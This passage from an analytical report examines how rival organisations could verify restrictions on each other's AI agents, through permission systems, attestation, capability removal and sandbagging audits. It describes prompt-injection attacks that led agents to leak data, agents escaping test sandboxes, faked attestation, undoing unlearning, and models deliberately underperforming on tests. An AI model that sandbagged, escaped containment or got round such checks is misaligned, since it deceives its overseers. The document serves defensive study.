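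Limits on each action don't solve this. If A caps descriptions at 500 characters and the agent proposes one change a minute, it can still send out 30,000 characters in its hour, or about ten pages of A's code. A rule that checks one description at a time would pass all sixty. Surapani and colleagues use the term "aggregation bounds" for limits on what permitted actions may add up to, and name them among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A can easily count characters, but it is much harder to write a rule that detects when a series of harmless-looking changes makes a meter vulnerable.

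### How well permission systems work, and what they cost

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The danger is that a hidden command could trick this model into granting new permissions. Progent therefore passes every update to a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical rules fits inside another. An update takes effect automatically only if

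allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old),

meaning that the new rules allow no call that the old ones blocked. Anything wider needs approval from a person or from a setting that the owner chose in advance. Only 6% of updates needed it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant commands in the material the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests imitated a careless user by having Progent approve every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

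Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write.

In CaMeL, a stricter system from 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails or web pages but has no tools. Text from a web page can therefore affect which branch runs, but it can't add a step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

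Protecting each agent this way doesn't fully protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted a command in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels.

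They then ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The cost in ordinary work was often large:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
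|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks it did not refuse) | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If a file referred to a second file, an ordinary agent could open the second file, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already included that step. Stronger models generally write better plans and lose less. GPT-5.5 still lost about 21 percentage points. It had no measured gain in security because none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 needs no protection, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every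 leading model in large competitions.

For A, the lost work adds to *k*, the cost of the restriction. It doesn't help B tell a greedy A from a security-seeking one, because both need their meters repaired equally. A greedy A also has reason to install Progent or CaMeL, because it doesn't want outsiders to hijack its agent. B benefits when A installs them, because a hijacked agent at A could attack B against A's wishes, but B learns almost nothing about A's motives.

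### When a sincere restriction fails

These tests measure whether an outsider can misdirect an agent through the content it reads, not whether a capable agent can escape a sandbox when its own task gives it a reason to. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached real organisations' systems from test environments meant to contain them.

An owner can therefore restrict an agent in good faith and still fail to contain it, so a breach is weaker evidence about the owner's intentions than it would be if containment were more reliable. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking. If a security-seeking A would have a breach in 10% of years and a greedy A in 15%, because a greedy A takes less care or sometimes causes a breach, then a breach raises the chance that A is greedy from 50% to only 60%. If better sandboxes cut the security-seeking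 A's rate to 1% but left the greedy A's at 15%, a breach would raise that chance to 94%.

A greedy A could exploit this by attacking B and blaming a faulty sandbox. B can guard against that by keeping count of breaches. On the first set of figures, breaches in three successive years would raise the chance that A is greedy to 77%, if each year's risk is independent. A's response to a breach may be better evidence of its motives than the breach itself. A security-seeking A has reason to warn B quickly, stop the agent and hand over the relevant logs, while a greedy A would be reluctant to give up whatever it took.

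### What the counterpart can see

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. Veski and colleagues assume that the software handling the tokens and the central server issuing them both follow the rules. B can't assume either of these things about A.

A writes the policy, issues the tokens and runs the sandbox, so one of its administrators could give the patching agent internet access in a few minutes and revoke it before B's next inspection. B would normally see neither the policy nor the change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, stresses that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

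The information that agents give each other doesn't fill the gap. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent can publish a card listing its skills. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agent's operator writes the card and nobody else vouches for how the agent behaves. They also find that current credentials can prove which program is making a request but not what it will do next.

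B controls its own machines, so it can require a delegation token from any visiting agent and refuse every request outside the token's scope. This works for agents that request access, but an intruder doesn't need a token.

A could also show B the tokens it issues for work on its own network. If the tokens were macaroons, B couldn't check them without A's secret, which would also let B create tokens for A's systems. Veski and colleagues mention an alternative called Biscuits, which anyone can check with a public key, though they are larger and slower. Even then, B would know only that A had issued a narrow token, not whether A had also issued a broader one.

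A more promising arrangement would adapt Progent's rule about wider permissions, though nobody appears to have tested this between rivals. A would show B its policy and agree that any expansion needs B's approval. Both companies could run the solver on each new version, so B wouldn't have to examine every small change or trust A's description of it. A would have to disguise the names of its machines and tools, or a greedy B could use the policy to map A's network. B would also need proof that A's machines enforce the policy it has seen, such as a statement signed by the hardware. That proof would not cover a second agent that A runs elsewhere.

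## How attestation proves what is running

Remote attestation can prove to B what A's machines are running. The hardware identifies the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the machine's operator can't read. Attestation is meant to expose the kind of secret change that, in the earlier example, let a greedy A accept a restriction at a loss of 8 instead of 30.

### From loading the code to checking the signature

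The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It is designed so that even an administrator who controls the machine's operating system cannot read or change what is inside. Some TEEs hold a single small program, while newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole operating system.

Suppose A publishes the source code of the program that checks its patching agent's requests against the agreed policy. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the standard procedure, which would work like this for A and B:

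1. A loads the program into the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of it, *m*, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character of the code.
2. B sends an input, *x*, that includes a random number it has never used before.
3. The program processes *x*, along with any secret material from A, and produces an output, *r*.
4. The program computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), which ties the output to B's input.
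5. The hardware puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with its protected key.
6. B checks the document in three ways.

| What B checks | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The signature, using the hardware provider's public certificate | The document is a forgery, or someone altered it |
| *m*, against a hash that B computes from the published code | A ran a different program |
| *d*, against the input and output that B has | Someone changed the output, or A reused an old document |

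The check on *d* depends on the check on *m*, because the hardware will sign any value of *d* that the program supplies. B can trust *d* only if the program is the published one, which computes *d* correctly. B also has to build the source code into exactly the same program as A did. Build tools often insert details such as the date, so A must publish a build procedure that gives the same result every time.

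A's own software can carry the evidence but can't change it without being detected. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines. The processor attaches a code, computed with a secret key, to its report. A separate protected program checks the code and then signs the report with a key that outsiders can verify. If A's software changes the report on the way, the code no longer matches and the protected program doesn't sign it.

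### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues applied attestation to a problem close to B's. Developers who offer AI agents online often advertise a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe answers or tool calls. Users can't see whether the developer runs it. The developer may have carelessly set it up wrongly or dishonestly switched it off. Developers don't want to open their agents to inspection, because the instructions inside are trade secrets.

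The proof-of-guardrail system measures only the guardrail and a wrapper program around it. The developer loads the private agent afterwards as secret data. The wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model and applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. Users can then verify the guardrail without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues built this for the open-source agent OpenClaw, using Nitro Enclaves, the TEE of Amazon's cloud service AWS. They ran the agent as a Telegram bot, and users could ask for a proof in the chat. The agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. The published code shows which outside services the agent contacts, but users have to decide for themselves whether to trust those services.

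The researchers then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. The researchers did not attack the hardware or try to steal its key in these trials, so the results show only that the checks work when the TEE itself works.

Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine it was compared with. Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to Nitro's need to hold the guardrail and a complete operating system in memory, which requires a larger machine. A company that already uses a large machine would probably pay a smaller premium. Even at the full price, a year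 of continuous operation costs about $1,700. A greedy A would pay that as readily as a security-seeking one, as with the audit fee in the earlier example.

Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can look for ways around it. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also disable the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to written instructions that the machine can't execute as code.

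The chat version has another gap, because *d* covers the agent's answer but not the user's question. A developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

A proof attached to an answer also doesn't address B's main worry, which is an attack by A's agent. B seldom receives answers from that agent, and an attack would come without a proof. B would need repeated attestations of the program that controls A's outgoing connections, and some assurance that the agent can't bypass that program.

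### What other schemes measure

By design, proof-of-guardrail does not measure the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) instead checks an agent's model, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When an agent from another organisation makes a request, the receiving organisation compares a report of what the agent is running with an approved configuration in the agent's credentials.

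In tests of the check, an attacker replaced the model behind an agent. Without the check, this attack succeeded every time because the substitute model did its job normally and raised no suspicion. The check stopped every such attack, as well as every attempt to alter the system prompt. The models alone had resisted only 27% of the attempts to alter the prompt.

However, the tests simulated all eight organisations in one process on one computer, without a TEE. Nguyen and Husain have also released the checks as an installable package, but the results don't come from it. They acknowledge that the agent's own host reports what it is running, so a compromised host could send a false report. B would face this problem, since A would both write the approved configuration and report whether its agent matched it.

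*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named Omega that uses hardware to measure nearly everything that affects an agent. The measurements cover the startup software, the graphics processor that runs the model, the program that supervises the agents, the agent's code, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result. The supervising program enforces the policy outside the agent, for instance by allowing it to buy an item only once, and keeps a log in which later changes can be detected.

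Bodea and colleagues report that measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can store these results in protected memory and reuse them, so a new task requires measuring only its input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. This makes it practical to attest every task instead of inspecting the system once a month.

Omega comes closest to what B wants, because it ties the policy to the software that enforces it. The prototype ran on real AMD and NVIDIA hardware but lacked the hardware privilege levels that keep agents away from the supervising program in the full design. Bodea and colleagues also ran their tests without trusted boot, which measures each piece of software as the machine starts. They used an automated tool to prove that the attestation protocol is secure, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

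Agents can also gain tools after an inspection. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that an agent's program and credentials can stay the same while it acquires a web browser from a plugin store. Zhou proposes certificates that support three guarantees:

- **Capability integrity:** the certificate covers the model and every tool, and any change invalidates it until a person or organisation approves the new set.
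- **Behavioural verifiability:** others can check that the agent ran the model it declared.
- **Interaction auditability:** signed and linked records let investigators reconstruct what agents sent to each other.

For capability integrity, the issuer hashes the list of tools and puts the hash in the certificate. A service grants access only if

H(tools now) = H(tools in the certificate).

Suppose A's patching agent has a certificate for reading code, running tests and proposing changes. If someone adds a network scanner, the hashes no longer match and the agent loses access. The hash covers the code of an open-source tool but only the public description of a closed-source one, so a closed-source supplier could change what its tool does without changing the hash.

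Zhou also built a version for organisations that want to keep their tools secret. An agent can prove it has a valid certificate while revealing only some of the contents. Checking such a proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 for an ordinary certificate. This might ease A's fear of exposing its network to B. But if the proof hides the tools, B can't tell whether one of them is a network scanner, so A would have to reveal enough to answer that question.

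Zhou tested these certificates in software with real language models, but not in a TEE. The design also assumes that agents may misbehave but people and organisations will not. But B doubts A's managers, who could approve a network scanner and issue a valid certificate for it.

Other schemes provide evidence about how a developer trained or tested a model. Chantasantitam and colleagues call this property attestation. Their system, PAL\*M, runs an operation such as fine-tuning or evaluation in a TEE and signs a statement linking the inputs to the result. Training data can be too large for protected memory, and the training program reads it in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that, like addition, doesn't depend on their order. If someone swaps a record on the disk, the combined hash changes. The prototype ran on an Intel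 processor with an NVIDIA H100, and PAL\*M added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety tests, letting users check that the model they are using has passed an audit while the developer keeps the model secret. A's supplier could use this method to show B that the model behind A's agent had done badly in a hacking test. B would check that the model's hash in the test record matched the one in the agent's attestation. The bad score might not show that the model lacks the skill.

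| Scheme | What it links | How its designers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | Guardrail and answer | A working agent in Amazon's TEE |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, tools and system prompt | A simulation without a TEE |
| Omega | Almost the whole system, including the policy | A TEE prototype without some internal protections |
| Zhou's certificates | Model and exact set of tools | A software prototype without a TEE |
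| PAL\*M | Data, operation and result | A TEE prototype |

### Checking without special hardware

B could also check which model A's agent used through replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model on a recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. This works only if the model gives nearly the same output each time it runs on the same input.

Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The score was the share of characters that matched, position by position:

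| Comparison | Average match |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 16.9% |
| Models from different providers | 11.4% |

The measure penalizes small differences heavily, because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Still, replay could easily expose a model substituted for Claude Haiku 4.5. An honest run of Kimi K2.5, however, differs from the previous run almost as much as another model's run would.

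Passing more checks limits how often a substitute can behave differently. If A's model passes *n* checks on randomly chosen inputs, B can be 99% confident that it diverges on no more than this share of similar inputs:

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

That is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. But a greedy A may need only one exception. If it installs a model that behaves differently on one input in 10,000, then two hundred random checks would have about a 2% chance of finding this.

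Zhou also trained hidden triggers into three small open models. Replay detected the altered models in at least 90% of trials in every test setup, because the training had also changed their ordinary answers. A developer who worked harder to preserve those answers might be harder to catch.

Replay also needs a truthful record of the input. In Zhou's design, the sender signs each input so that the agent can't invent a harmless one afterwards. But A's own staff give A's agent most of its work, so a greedy A could have its staff and its agent record the same false input. In a chain of agents, if nobody can verify one agent's output, a later agent may process that output correctly and still produce a result that B can't trust.

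A zero-knowledge proof needs neither special hardware nor a repeated run. It lets A prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, and B wouldn't have to trust a chip maker. But proving every step that a large model takes is slow. Zhou cites about 120 seconds per interaction for BAID, a system that proves the full computation of a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an agent that called its model 60 times in an hour would need two hours of proving.

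Zhou's own zero-knowledge proofs take 0.17 seconds for an output of about 1,000 characters and 0.75 seconds for 4,000. They are fast because they prove only that two texts match closely enough. B would still have to trust whoever ran the model the second time.

| Method | What B has to trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The hardware provider, and anyone who can open the machine | Answers 25–38% slower in Jin and colleagues' tests | Physical attacks |
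| Replay | The record of inputs | Running the model again | Rare exceptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the full computation | The mathematics and the proving software | About 120 seconds per interaction in Zhou's example | Too slow for most agents |

Of these methods, only a TEE could today cover every action of an agent that has to respond to intruders within seconds. B could still use replay for occasional checks on the model, and A could keep full proofs for a few decisions that can wait.

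### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. To judge that, B has to read the published code or rely on someone who has, and either reader could miss a flaw that lets forbidden requests through. B can verify all of a language model's billions of weights, but reading them reveals little about how the agent will behave.

Approved code can also do harm when an attacker feeds it hostile instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents AEGIS, a system that monitors an agent's behaviour instead of measuring its code. AEGIS tracks which files, tools and network addresses an agent uses on a shared research computer, and can stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In tests, it detected all four kinds of attack. But AEGIS assumes that the defender controls the computers it monitors. B doesn't control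 A's computers, so B would need attestation to know that A was running such a monitor and hadn't weakened it.

Even a program that works perfectly can act on false information, for instance if A's staff have labelled one of B's servers as A's own. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes having independent sources confirm the facts behind each risky action. Before an agent can install new software, for example, one service would have to confirm that the tests passed and another that a security scan found nothing serious. Each confirmation carries a number unique to that action, so the agent can't reuse it for another.

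A and B could adapt this by asking an outside registry to confirm who owns an address before A's agent connects to it. Salfeld-Nebgen stresses that a valid signature shows only that the source signed the statement, not that it is true. If A is greedy, it might bribe the registry or steal its key.

The facts can also change after a check. Salfeld-Nebgen's confirmations expire for this reason, and attestations need a similar limit. If B accepts an attestation for an hour, A could pass the check at two o'clock, load a different program at five past, and restore the original before three. Asking for a new attestation every minute would leave A less time to do this, but B would still have to ensure that A's agent couldn't reach the outside world from a machine that had stopped sending attestations.

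### Who made the chip and who can open the machine

Attestation moves some of B's trust from A to the company whose keys sign the attestation. Jin and colleagues rely on AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. PAL\*M relies on Intel and NVIDIA, and Omega on AMD and NVIDIA. Two electricity companies in the same country may both trust any of these firms. A government might not accept a signature from a company in a rival state, since the rival could order the company to sign a false statement. This is an inference from how the keys work, but the problem would limit attestation most in the disputes between states that Patell and Guest describe.

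The key also belongs to particular hardware. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of an agent, and that only a link to hardware can show which copy is which. Attestation therefore lets B recognise the copy on a known machine, but it doesn't reveal how many other copies A is running.

Physical possession of the machine is a more immediate problem. Most of these systems are designed to protect a customer from a cloud provider's software. PAL\*M and Omega both exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and neither claims to stop side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. These exclusions may be reasonable when Amazon guards the building and has little to gain from helping A deceive B. But if the server is in A's own computer room, A can open it whenever it likes, and A is the party B distrusts.

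In 2025, two teams showed that someone with physical access can defeat these protections cheaply. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues) broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with equipment that cost about $50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and showed that such keys could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's protected graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections, and AMD said it planned no fix for *TEE.fail*.

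With a stolen attestation key, A could sign any measurement, so B's three checks would all pass even while A ran a different program. A greedy A that would lose 30 by accepting a real restriction would have a strong reason to spend $1,000 on faking one. Attestation from a machine in A's own building is therefore weak evidence of what is running if A is determined to cheat.

A and B could put the machine in a data centre owned by a company they both trust, and let B's inspectors look for signs of tampering. But the data centre's staff could then use the same physical attacks to read the network maps and passwords that A's agent needs.

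## Showing that a model lacks an offensive capability

Even if attestation tells B exactly which model A's agent is running, B still has to find out whether that model can break into a network. Arms inspectors can sometimes answer such questions with an instrument. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that had identical first stages, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights have no such signature, so B has to rely on what the developer did in training and on how the model performs in tests.

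A developer who claims that a model "can't hack" could mean any of three things:

| Claim | How the developer would achieve it | How someone with the weights could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the skill | Filtering the training data | Train the model on the missing material |
| The model lost the skill | Unlearning, which is further training meant to disrupt the skill | Retrain it briefly, or load a copy saved before the unlearning |
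| The model has the skill but won't use it | Refusal training, or a separate filter on requests and answers | Retrain it briefly, or run it without the filter |

Patell and Guest point out that a refusal can reassure a rival only if it holds even when the model's own operator asks for an attack. Dangerous skills can appear as a by-product of general progress, so keeping a model free of them usually takes deliberate effort.

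### Refusal and filters

In refusal training, a developer gives the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This is a kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the argument that such training puts a behavioural "wrapper" around the model's capabilities but leaves the capabilities intact. Anyone who has the weights can remove the wrapper with a small amount of further fine-tuning.

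A filter, like the guardrails described earlier, is a separate program and doesn't change the model. Customers who use the model through the developer's servers can't switch the filter off, but the developer can. The filter may therefore seriously hinder A without hindering A's supplier.

Patell and Guest suggest that refusals might still reassure a rival state if American developers wrote respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. They think such a clause would send some signal even if people could easily get around it, and a stronger one if institutions made it hard to remove. The rival would then be relying more on the institutions than on the model.

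### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to damage the skill itself. A widely used method called RMU pushes the model's internal representations of dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its representations of harmless text as they were. The model then answers dangerous questions badly instead of refusing to answer.

Unlearning usually does only shallow damage to a capability. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning is about as fragile as refusal training, since both mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

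A company could even undo unlearning by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. If A adapted such a model to its own paperwork, A might unknowingly restore the skill.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a sturdier unlearning method. The paper warns against treating unlearning as a complete safety guarantee, because its tests covered only one way of recovering the removed knowledge.

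Even sturdy unlearning would not solve B's problem if B distrusts the developer, because the developer had a model with the skill beforehand and may have kept a copy. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes methods that steer dangerous knowledge into a designated set of weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. These methods cope better than filters with dangerous text mislabelled as harmless, but the developer still has the complete model until it makes the deletion, and B can't see whether it saved a copy.

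### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid creating a dangerous model in the first place by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

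The filtered models knew much less of the dangerous biology than an unfiltered one, and in the harder of two test formats they did no better than chance. Their unrelated abilities were not measurably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

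O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a longer one would cost little more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training material, since the test questions and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. However, a developer attacking its own model would largely avoid this problem, because filtering its data would also have given it a collection of the documents it removed as dangerous.

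Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

Because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Trained with token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Reversing the token filtering also took 13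 times as much medical text as reversing the unlearning method RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, again using medicine as the skill to remove. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

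| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression was about five times harder to undo in the larger model, while unlearning added little to filtering at either size. But undoing the suppression in the larger model took 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion it was trained on, so any developer who could afford the original training could also afford to reverse the suppression.

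These counts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure something different. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about dangerous biology. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary well before its facts.

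### Why hacking may be harder to filter out

None of these three studies tried to remove a model's ability to hack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking probably falls in between. It draws on facts about particular flaws, but Zhuo and colleagues argued that a model that reasons well about code can work out an attack itself.

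A filter broad enough to prevent that might remove much of what the model needs for programming. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised the error on medical questions by 4.09 and the error on biology questions by 0.59, so it also did limited damage to the neighbouring subject. The skill closest to hacking is finding and repairing flaws, which is the work A wants its agent to do.

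Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions along with a paper's abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. So if A's agent can search the web, or if A's staff can give it a manual on breaking into networks, it may quickly gain the knowledge that filtering kept out.

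B would also need evidence that the filtering took place. A system like PAL\*M could show which records went into training, but B would still need someone to examine their contents. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

### What a failed test can show

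B could ignore the training history and test the finished model. If the model breaks into a realistic test network, B knows that it has the skill, but B learns much less if it fails, because the evaluators may have written poor instructions or given the model too little time or the wrong tools. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and nobody can be sure of having done it fully. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

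Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can break into networks. A model without the skill always fails the test, and a model with it fails 20% of the time because of poor elicitation. A failure then lowers B's estimate from 50% to 17%. But if the developer could make a skilled model fail 90% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate only to 47%. Attesting the test result would not change this.

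Even a test conducted honestly may not measure the skill it is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of dangerous biology. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

The cause of a low score is also hard to determine. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model to be about as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, though more capable overall. A successful reduction would produce roughly this pattern, but outsiders would need an otherwise identical model, trained without the reduction, to know whether Anthropic's efforts had worked or the model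 had improved more at other things.

### How well auditors detect underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could catch models that underperform. The UK AI Security Institute ran the exercise with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Each of those two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, which proved that it had the skill. Another team had to identify the two without knowing the password.

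The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three normal models of underperforming and missing one of the two that did. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

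Training a model on a single correct example from the test worked best, restoring the full performance of every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved normal models too, so the auditors couldn't reliably tell from an improvement which models had been hiding capabilities.

That ambiguity matters less to B than it did to the auditors, because B wants to know what A's agent could do. If one example is enough to bring out a skill, A can bring it out too. B could therefore treat the score after training as the model's real level, whatever the reason for the earlier score. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it.

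But B would need permission to train the model, and the developer might refuse for fear of revealing how it works. The method may also work less well outside the game. It may be easier to elicit hidden capabilities from models that respond to a password than from models that underperform because of their own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas a network intrusion takes many steps and can succeed in many ways. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors, so their results don't establish a general detection rate.

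The game does fit B's situation in that the team that prepared the models could train them to underperform, as a malicious developer might. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer can also cause sandbagging by mistake, for example with shallow unlearning. If a supposedly missing skill returned after one example, B would know that the claim was false but not whether the developer had lied.

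### One model in two tiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use, while only a few vetted partners can use Mythos 5. When classifiers in Fable 5 detect a risky request about a subject such as cyber security or biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these requests.

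Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as developing exploits. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would mostly be measuring the classifiers and the older model. Anthropic also published the results for Mythos 5, so outsiders don't have to guess whether Fable 5's low score hides a skill.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as having "identical model weights", with Mythos 5.1 reserved for vetted people and organisations. But everyone may now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review, so business customers can use the stronger tier for defensive work without direct access to it.

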